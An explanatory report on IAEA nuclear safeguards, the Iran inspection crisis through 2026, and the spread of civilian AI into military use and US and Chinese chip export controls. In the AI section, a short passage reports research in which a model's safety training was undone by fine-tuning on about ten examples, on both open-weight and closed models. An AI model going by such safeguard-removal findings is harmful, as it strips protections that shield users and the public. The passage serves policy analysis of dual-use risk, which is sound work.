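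Russia and some other states objected to earlier versions of this approach because they feared that political judgement or intelligence from hostile governments would determine whom the agency inspected. Standard times and goals partly address this concern by tying the level of effort to a country's technical capabilities. The agency must still use judgement when the evidence is a satellite image or a foreign government's tip. By June 2025 it had applied the refined method to 45 states, all of which it already considered free of undeclared activity. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them.

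Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, so the older methods still make up much of inspectors' work.

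Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state under safeguards. For a state with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it can at most conclude that declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol in force, the agency can reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* its nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities. To do so, its staff must have found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activity. Their search is wide, but finding nothing does not prove that nothing exists. The conclusion also covers only one year, and the agency can withhold it the next.

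According to the IAEA, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force as of 30 June 2025, 138 of them alongside a comprehensive agreement. Guinea and Somalia added theirs in 2026, bringing the total to at least 146. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the agency reached the broader conclusion, its strongest assurance, for 75 states in 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements. In 2024 it had also reached that conclusion for 75 states, with 61 still under evaluation, so protocols are coming into force faster than the number of states with the broader conclusion is growing.

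When the IAEA cannot reach the broader conclusion for a country, that does not necessarily mean it suspects the country of wrongdoing. The European Union notes that the agency could not reach this conclusion for Ukraine because the war kept it from checking some declared material, though it found nothing to suggest a weapons effort. Iran's case is much more serious because the agency could draw no conclusion at all about material at several Iranian plants.

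Many countries with almost no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol that suspends most inspection. Under the original text, the state does not have to send an initial report, and the agency cannot check whether the state qualifies. The Board tightened the terms in 2005, but 13 states still operated under the old ones in June 2025. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states.

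Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol in the year to June 2025, so inspectors can now apply the full comprehensive agreement there. It has not signed an Additional Protocol, which remains voluntary. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that a proposed agreement on American nuclear exports would neither require one nor bar the kingdom from enrichment or reprocessing. The head of the IAEA defended the agreement's inspection terms that November. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Short notice makes it harder to hide misuse of a declared plant, but it would not have helped inspectors find Iraq's calutrons, because Iraq had not declared them.

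Even the protocol may be too weak when a government has already concealed nuclear work. In a study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment, a former head of the agency's safeguards department argued that to give timely assurance that nothing remained hidden in such cases, inspectors would need more authority than the comprehensive agreement and the protocol together provide.

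## 2002 to 2026: Iran and the limits of inspection

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970 and accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1974. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group told a press conference that the government had built nuclear plants without reporting them, including an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water project at Arak. Inspectors visited the named sites in February 2003 and later confirmed some of the group's claims. Nothing in the IAEA's own accounts had indicated this work, though the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that American officials already knew about at least some of it.

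By November 2003 inspectors had uncovered much of what Iran had hidden. Iran had imported uranium without declaring it, used some of it to test centrifuges, enriched more with lasers, and separated plutonium from uranium irradiated in a research reactor in Tehran. Each step could have a civil use, but Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to report them.

The IAEA's Board delayed referring the case to the UN Security Council because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily but never ratified it. In August 2005, under a new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, it resumed converting uranium into the compounds that enrichment requires. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. Two days later Iran announced that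 it would stop applying the protocol, so the referral at first reduced inspectors' access.

### The claim to a right

Iran says that it enriches uranium to fuel present and future power stations, and that Article IV of the NPT protects its right to do so. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has said that the country "cannot give up enrichment", according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Article IV is worded too generally to settle whether it protects a right to enrich.

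The Security Council overrode the claim. In 2005 the Board had asked Iran to suspend enrichment, though no law then required it to. In 2006 a Council resolution made suspension compulsory, and under the UN Charter such an obligation prevails over any other treaty. In a later resolution, the Council still acknowledged Iran's rights under Article IV. Iran did not comply with most of these demands, and four of the six resolutions the Council passed between 2006 and 2010 imposed sanctions or other restrictions.

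Most evidence about Iran's intentions dates from before 2004. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until the autumn of 2003. In 2015 the IAEA judged that, before the end of 2003, Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating such work. Iran denies ever having worked on a bomb.

Whether Iran broke the NPT's ban on making weapons remains unclear, partly because the treaty has no procedure for deciding. The US State Department argued in 2005 that the programme's secrecy and weak economic case showed that Iran was trying to build weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that not all experts accept apparent intentions as proof of a violation. In 1968, an American official told the Senate that making parts "which could only have relevance" to a nuclear explosive would be a clear sign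 of a violation, though he thought other activities might also count. A centrifuge does not meet that test because it also has a civil use.

The IAEA has little authority over weapons work that involves no nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its head, said in 2005 that it had no mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization". Inspectors may ask to visit sites without uranium or plutonium, but member states disagree about how far the right to enter extends.

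### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany. Iran accepted limits that no safeguards agreement contains, and the other parties lifted sanctions.

| | Limit under the 2015 deal | Iran just before the strikes of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | Up to 60% |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 9,874.9 kg |
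| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest model, at one plant | Old and newer models, at three plants |

Together, the limits meant that Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a first bomb, which would have given inspectors time to raise the alarm and governments time to respond. The oldest centrifuge model does a little under one separative work unit a year, so 5,060 of them could do roughly 4,500. Making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, but using the permitted stock would have saved about 900, leaving about 4,500.

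The deal also closed off other routes. Iran disabled the core of the unfinished reactor at Arak, which would have produced plutonium well suited to weapons, and agreed to rebuild it to a safer design. It promised not to make uranium metal, a key step in building a bomb, for 15 years. The IAEA gained electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. It also gained cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts, because a state that can build centrifuges unobserved can equip a secret plant. Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol and agreed to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

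Iran kept to the limits for more than three years. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In July 2019 Iran began to exceed one limit after another, citing a clause that allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany rejected that argument, although the US government had read the clause much the same way.

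In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and ended the extra monitoring. After the Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran in June 2022, Iran had the IAEA remove all the cameras installed under the deal. The IAEA lost its unbroken record of where Iran's centrifuges and their parts were, which it calls continuity of knowledge. It says it cannot restore that record.

Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement set no ceiling on enrichment, but inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under it, and they measured the stock of enriched uranium as it grew. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has produced such material.

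Enriched to 60 per cent, the stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed could have enriched enough of it for one bomb in about nine days, not counting the time to rearrange them. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi has warned that the whole stock could supply up to ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

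### June 2025

A second dispute concerned older work. Since 2019 the IAEA had reported processed uranium particles at three places Iran had never declared. Iran offered a possible explanation for one, and the agency closed that question in 2023. For the other two, Iran suggested sabotage and said the agency was relying on false documents supplied by Israel. Grossi told the Board that Iran had tried to "sanitize" the locations.

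In a routine accounting check in 2022, inspectors also weighed uranium that Iran had moved from a laboratory to a conversion plant and found that the amount did not match Iran's declaration. The matter was settled in February 2024, when Iran sent corrected figures, but Iran withdrew them that October and the discrepancy was again unresolved.

Grossi summarised these issues in an assessment on 31 May 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* says the assessment contains clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but none of a current illicit weapons programme. The association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that on 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The Board also declared that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no material,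 but it delayed a report to the Security Council to give Iran a last chance to cooperate.

Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks hit seven facilities that had held nuclear material, including all three working enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

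The air campaign started a day after the Board's finding and must have taken much longer to plan, so the finding can hardly have caused it. But *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) notes that the finding seemed to begin the escalation that ended in the strikes, and the timing made it easy for Iran to present the agency as an accomplice. Iran also accused Grossi of bias.

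In September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, including at the bombed sites. Britain, France and Germany had already begun to restore UN sanctions, and when the Board demanded full cooperation on 20 November, ten weeks after the signing, Iran declared the agreement void.

The sanctions returned through a mechanism called snapback. Any party to the 2015 deal could notify the Security Council of a serious breach, and the Council would then vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions came back automatically. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to stop them. In 2015 Russia and China accepted the kind of veto-proof penalties that Baruch had sought in 1946, but only against one country and for ten years.

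The three European governments started the snapback process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. China, Iran and Russia reject the result, arguing that the Europeans had stopped meeting their own commitments under the deal, skipped its dispute procedure, and so lost the right to use snapback.

### What inspectors could see in November 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, reported in Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), and Grossi expected his staff to return. But the fighting resumed. In the week of the Board's September meeting, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

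By late November, inspectors had still not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Bushehr is the least worrying part of the programme because it is an ordinary power reactor.

Nobody outside Iran has publicly accounted for the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Araghchi said in March 2026 that Iran's enriched uranium lay "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The month before, the IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its 20 and 60 per cent material. The vehicles might have been carrying uranium, repair crews or soil to block the entrance, and satellite images cannot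 show which. The agency aims to detect the diversion of such material within one month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check the material for seventeen months.

The IAEA also does not know the exact location or condition of the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is inside the bombed tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If the plant survived, Iran might have both a stock of uranium close to weapons grade and a place to enrich it further.

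The evidence does not show that Iran is building a bomb. The American director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Iran said the same. But the IAEA could not confirm this. It told its members on 13 November that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi suggested "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return before a wider political agreement.

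### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

Iran gives three main reasons for refusing inspectors access, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank critical of Iran's government: the damaged sites are unsafe, hostilities continue, and no deal with the United States sets terms for access. Iran also argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. A senior Iranian diplomat ruled out access to the bombed sites before a final agreement that ends all sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026).

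Iranian officials also make a moral argument, with a foreign ministry spokesman blaming the supposed non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, made the same point in November. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports him saying that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect.

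The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that "safeguards obligations are not optional". In November they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's repeated statement that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. The IAEA says Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and that the agreement requires Iran to report promptly on the bombed plants and the material in them.

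Iran's arguments against inspection are stronger for some sites than for others. A collapsed enrichment hall may well be dangerous to enter, but 13 declared facilities escaped damage in June 2025, and inspectors were visiting only the three at Bushehr. Submitting a written report would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. The attacks also cannot explain why Iran failed to answer questions about uranium particles that inspectors had found years before.

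Iran has a serious reason to withhold that report. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to include the locations of the enriched uranium in his quarterly reports, which go to Board members. The United States, a Board member, had just bombed Iran's nuclear plants and would do so again, so a full declaration might serve as a target list. The strikes undermined the assumption behind safeguards that a state loses nothing by revealing where its material is.

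### From a finding to the Security Council

The IAEA can measure declared material, look for signs of undeclared work, demand explanations and report what it finds, but it cannot force its way into a building. If a government refuses, the case passes to other governments under the IAEA's Statute, going from the Director General to the Board and then to the Security Council. Under the safeguards agreement, the Board may also call an action "essential and urgent", and the state must then take it even during a formal dispute. Once the Board has found non-compliance and reported it, the Council decides whether the situation threatens international peace. It can then make the Board's demands binding, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes the resolution.

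In Iran's first case, the referral came a little over four months after the finding, and sanctions followed within the year. In the second, the referral took fifteen months. The Board voted for it on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Because Russia and China can veto any new measure, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely. Grossi appealed to Iran at a Council meeting on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic. The most important UN sanctions were already back in force, according to the governments that had restored them.

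Inspectors have often lost access after the Board put pressure on Iran. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol after the Board referred it to the Security Council in 2006, removed cameras after the 2022 resolution and ended the Cairo agreement after the November 2025 resolution. When the Board criticised it in November 2024, it started up more advanced centrifuges. The Board could hardly have ignored the violations, but each vote gave Iran an occasion to retaliate by restricting the access that inspectors needed most. The largest gains in access came through negotiation, in 2003 and 2015, when other governments had something to offer.

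### The Review Conference of 2026

NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty, and adopt a final document only by consensus. They failed to agree on one at the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026, as they had in 2015 and 2022. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it occupies.

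This time the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that negotiators had dropped a passage condemning the attacks on its inspected plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no possible compromise and never put the text to a decision.

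An agreement on Iran might not have saved the conference. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, also points to disputes over North Korea and Ukraine. The five nuclear-weapon states had also worked together to remove commitments on disarmament. The last draft replaced a call for urgent negotiations with one for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February.

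The American delegate blamed Iran for holding the other members hostage and suggested that review conferences might have lost their relevance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, in effect answered both sides in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). She notes that every legal obligation remains in force and warns the nuclear-weapon states that they cannot expect others to keep their promises while neglecting their own. The next conference is due in 2031.

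### Judging the record

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa gave up its weapons. Chatham House calls the NPT's record on proliferation impressive by historical standards. Hundreds of reactors and laboratories have operated under inspection, and the IAEA has never reported that a state built a bomb from material under its safeguards.

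Inspectors have also given warnings early enough for governments to act. They showed in 1992 that North Korea's declaration was false, fourteen years before its first nuclear test. In Iran they documented the hidden work within about a year of their first visits, and later recorded each breach of the 2015 limits. North Korea built a bomb despite the warning, and the Iranian case led to two wars.

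Those wars are the strongest argument against the system, although the agency did not start them. Israel had already destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq in 1981. IAEA members have declared that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, but the agency cannot punish an attacker, just as it cannot force Iran to admit inspectors. The 2025 strikes wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants and ended the inspections that had tracked its most dangerous material almost to the kilogram. Other governments might conclude that opening their plants to inspectors offers no protection, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built weapons, has not been attacked in this way.

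The rules are also unequal. The United States and Israel both bombed Iran's plants. The treaty permits the United States and four other countries to keep nuclear weapons, while Israel never joined and has an arsenal outside inspection. This inequality makes enforcement look selective and helps explain why some governments abstain when the Board votes. It does not excuse Iran's violations, since Iran accepted its obligations freely.

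The IAEA's share of the credit for the good record is hard to establish. Many states had other reasons not to build a bomb, including its cost, an alliance with a nuclear power, opposition at home, and suppliers who refused to sell the equipment. A government that drops the idea because inspectors might catch it leaves no record of that decision. States with no interest in weapons also accept the strictest inspections most readily, so comparing countries with and without the Additional Protocol would make the protocol look more effective than it is. The IAEA also relied partly on others for detection. Exiles gave the first public news of Natanz, and the United States supplied the photographs of North Korea's disguised buildings.

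Iran's record allows a rough comparison within a single country. Between 2016 and 2018 inspectors had wide access, and Iran kept its uranium stock and enrichment level low. Between 2021 and June 2025 they had less access, and Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The earlier access and restraint both came from a political bargain. The access did not cause the restraint, and Iran began to exceed the bargain's limits in 2019, when the extra monitoring was still in place. The inspectors' contribution was to tell the other parties first that Iran was keeping the bargain and later how far it had departed from it.

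## 2012 to 2026: how civilian AI became military technology, and the turn to export controls

Nuclear technology began in a weapons programme and later gained civil uses, whereas artificial intelligence mostly moved from civilian to military use. The US Defense Department paid for much of the early research, but the AI systems that armed forces now use grew out of work at universities and internet companies. By the time governments tried to restrict AI, civilians were already using it widely.

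### How one model serves many purposes

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. To classify a photograph, a computer turns the picture into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the weights in many successive layers, and ends with a score for each possible label, such as "dog" or "truck". The weights start out random. During training, the computer compares the scores with the right answers, calculates the error L, and shifts each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces it:

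new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where ∂L/∂w is how fast the error changes as that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. After enough of these steps, the model can label pictures it has never processed before.

The method works for almost any subject because nobody has to write rules for recognising a truck or any other object. The early layers learn to detect edges and textures, which appear in both family snapshots and drone video. A developer can therefore take a recogniser trained on ordinary photographs, train it a little further on labelled aerial pictures, and use it to find vehicles from the air.

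A language model learns in the same way, but its task is to predict the next fragment of a text. To do this well across much of the internet, it has to pick up grammar, facts, programming and some reasoning. The user chooses the purpose by typing an instruction, so the same model can summarise customer complaints or intercepted messages with no change to its weights.

Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. A common approximation for training a language model is

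C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments. Running the model takes only about 2 × N operations for each fragment. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion fragments, therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose an army adapts it with 100,000 documents of 1,000 fragments each. That takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one part in 150,000 of the original work.

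Enriching uranium for a power reactor takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In this example, training the civilian model takes more than 99.999 per cent of the compute needed to make the military one. Adapting the model depends on more than compute, however, since useful military documents may be scarce or secret and the adapted model may still make mistakes.

The finished weights would take up about 140 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers, where they can refuse customers and monitor use. Others publish them as "open-weight" models that anyone can download, run and alter. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The attack worked on an open model and also on a closed commercial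 one, because the company that owned the closed model let customers train it further.

### From photographs to drone video

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a model in ImageNet, an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from the model's top five for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The researchers had trained their model in under a week on two graphics cards designed for video games. Companies quickly adopted the technique to search photographs and filter content.

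The US military had more drone video than its analysts could watch. In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, set up Project Maven to apply commercial image recognition to footage from the campaign against Islamic State. The software would find and label objects such as vehicles and people, and analysts would interpret the results.

Google was one of the contractors. When the press revealed its role in March 2018, the company replied that the software only flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses". More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

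Both the company and its critics described the software accurately. A program that finds trucks in a video can help an analyst avoid hitting a bus or identify trucks to hit.

The protest changed Google's policy for some years, but other companies, including the data-analysis firm Palantir, took over the work. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. A year later Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

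Language models reached the armed forces faster because they needed less adaptation. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build planning tools that use models to help staff draft and compare courses of action. That July it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though the model's role was unclear. Anthropic and the Pentagon were soon in court after a dispute over the limits a supplier may set.

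Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including staff of the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to process military intelligence. They did this without signing a contract, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could not enforce them on a model that others had already downloaded. Meta said the version the researchers used was outdated. The case shows that the conversion was easy, but not that the resulting model worked well.

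### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use, and both matter to the balance of power. They differ on most of the features that made nuclear inspection possible:

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Radioactive material that leaves traces | Large data centres for training, but almost nothing once a model is finished |
| Cost of copying | Each bomb needs its own kilograms of fissile material | Close to zero for the weights |
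| Users | Power companies, laboratories and a few armed forces | Most industries and a large part of the public |
| Developers | Governments first, then licensed companies | Mainly private companies |
| Line between permitted and forbidden | The nuclear explosive, with a significant quantity as the inspectors' unit | No agreed forbidden product or quantity |
| Agreement about the danger | Broad since Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree |

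Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes a data centre that is hard to hide. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes one planned for Abu Dhabi that will draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. But being able to spot the data centre helps only before and during training. Afterwards, a thief who copies the weights can run the model on much smaller machines. The thief can also copy the weights again onto any computer that can hold them, whereas someone who steals enough plutonium for one bomb can make only one.

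Disagreement about the danger may also matter less than critics suggest. In 1946 governments largely agreed that atomic weapons threatened everyone but failed to control them. The United States and China have found some common ground on AI. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.

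The lack of a clear line between civilian and military AI is a more serious problem. Uranium enrichment has no physical threshold between the two uses either, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids one identifiable product. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, contrasts the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and that judgment would soon be out of date. The paper estimates that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the inspection procedures for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997.

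Several critics cited by Hatz conclude that the nuclear analogy is misleading. Klyman and Piliero object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect, and Sepasspour stresses that its development is fast and uncertain. Vaynman and Volpe give similar reasons for expecting AI to fall into their "dead zone" for arms control.

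Hatz accepts the differences but still thinks the comparison is useful. In the 43 works she reviewed, authors often use nuclear history in ways that do not require a close match. Some borrow its vocabulary. One group adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Others look for warnings, such as how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as a device to preserve an American lead. The plans of 1946 also make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss, because governments once considered equally bold ones.

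Hatz's argument answers critics who want to drop the comparison altogether, but it sets a low bar for usefulness. If a nuclear policy that would fail for AI still counts as a useful lesson, hardly any difference between the two technologies could show that the comparison is useless. Her selection of works also favours her conclusion. She included only works that draw on nuclear history for insights about AI and examine a nuclear case in enough depth, and writers who thought the comparison pointless had little reason to produce such studies.

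The comparison between AI and nuclear technology is most persuasive for inputs. Advanced chips, like fissile material, are physical, expensive and hard to make, and a few companies dominate their supply. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues borrow the logic of controlling inputs but warn that chips emit no radiation and that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a model's weights. The US government had already begun to restrict advanced chips.

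### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated these rules. The rules also cover many chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere, because the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods produced with American technology.

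BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia kept selling to China by making versions with slower data exchange, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped this speed condition, which brought both chips under control. It also extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

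American export law defines military end use as building a product into a weapon or other military item, or supporting the operation, repair, development or production of such items. Military end users include armed forces, national police, intelligence agencies and anyone whose work is meant to support a military end use. A language model that drafts a battle plan fits the definition of military end use awkwardly, because it is not part of any weapon, but the officers who use it are clearly military end users.

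US chip controls depend mainly on a chip's performance, its destination and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, so the government largely avoids having to tell peaceful computing from military computing. But the controls also restrict a great deal of peaceful computing, since a Chinese hospital needs a licence for a powerful chip just as the Chinese army does.

US export controls have changed direction several times since 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

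In January 2026 BIS relaxed the controls on China itself. It had reviewed licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with a presumption of denial, and now agreed to consider them case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a performance score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

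A laboratory can confirm how fast a chip is, but not what the buyer will compute with it. Several of the conditions protect American supply and have little to do with military use. Oddly, after the change BIS might approve chips for a Chinese company's data centre in China, but it still presumed that it would refuse the same chips for one in Malaysia.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips in another country, which let them train models without importing any. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), but this did not cover renting chips in data centres owned by others. In July BIS eased controls for the United Arab Emirates and limited access to AI chips there to approved organisations.

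A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using remote computing to get round restrictions on chip shipments (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, which together draw about a megawatt. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule counts the processing performance of linked data centres together, so that a company cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings.

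The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless they go to qualifying American companies. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department considers less of a threat. This exemption makes the way chips are used relevant again, because chips that recommend videos can also train language models. BIS also formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights.

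### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the others in biomedicine and solar power. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) groups the AI items under large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the technologies and state the recipient, destination and intended use.

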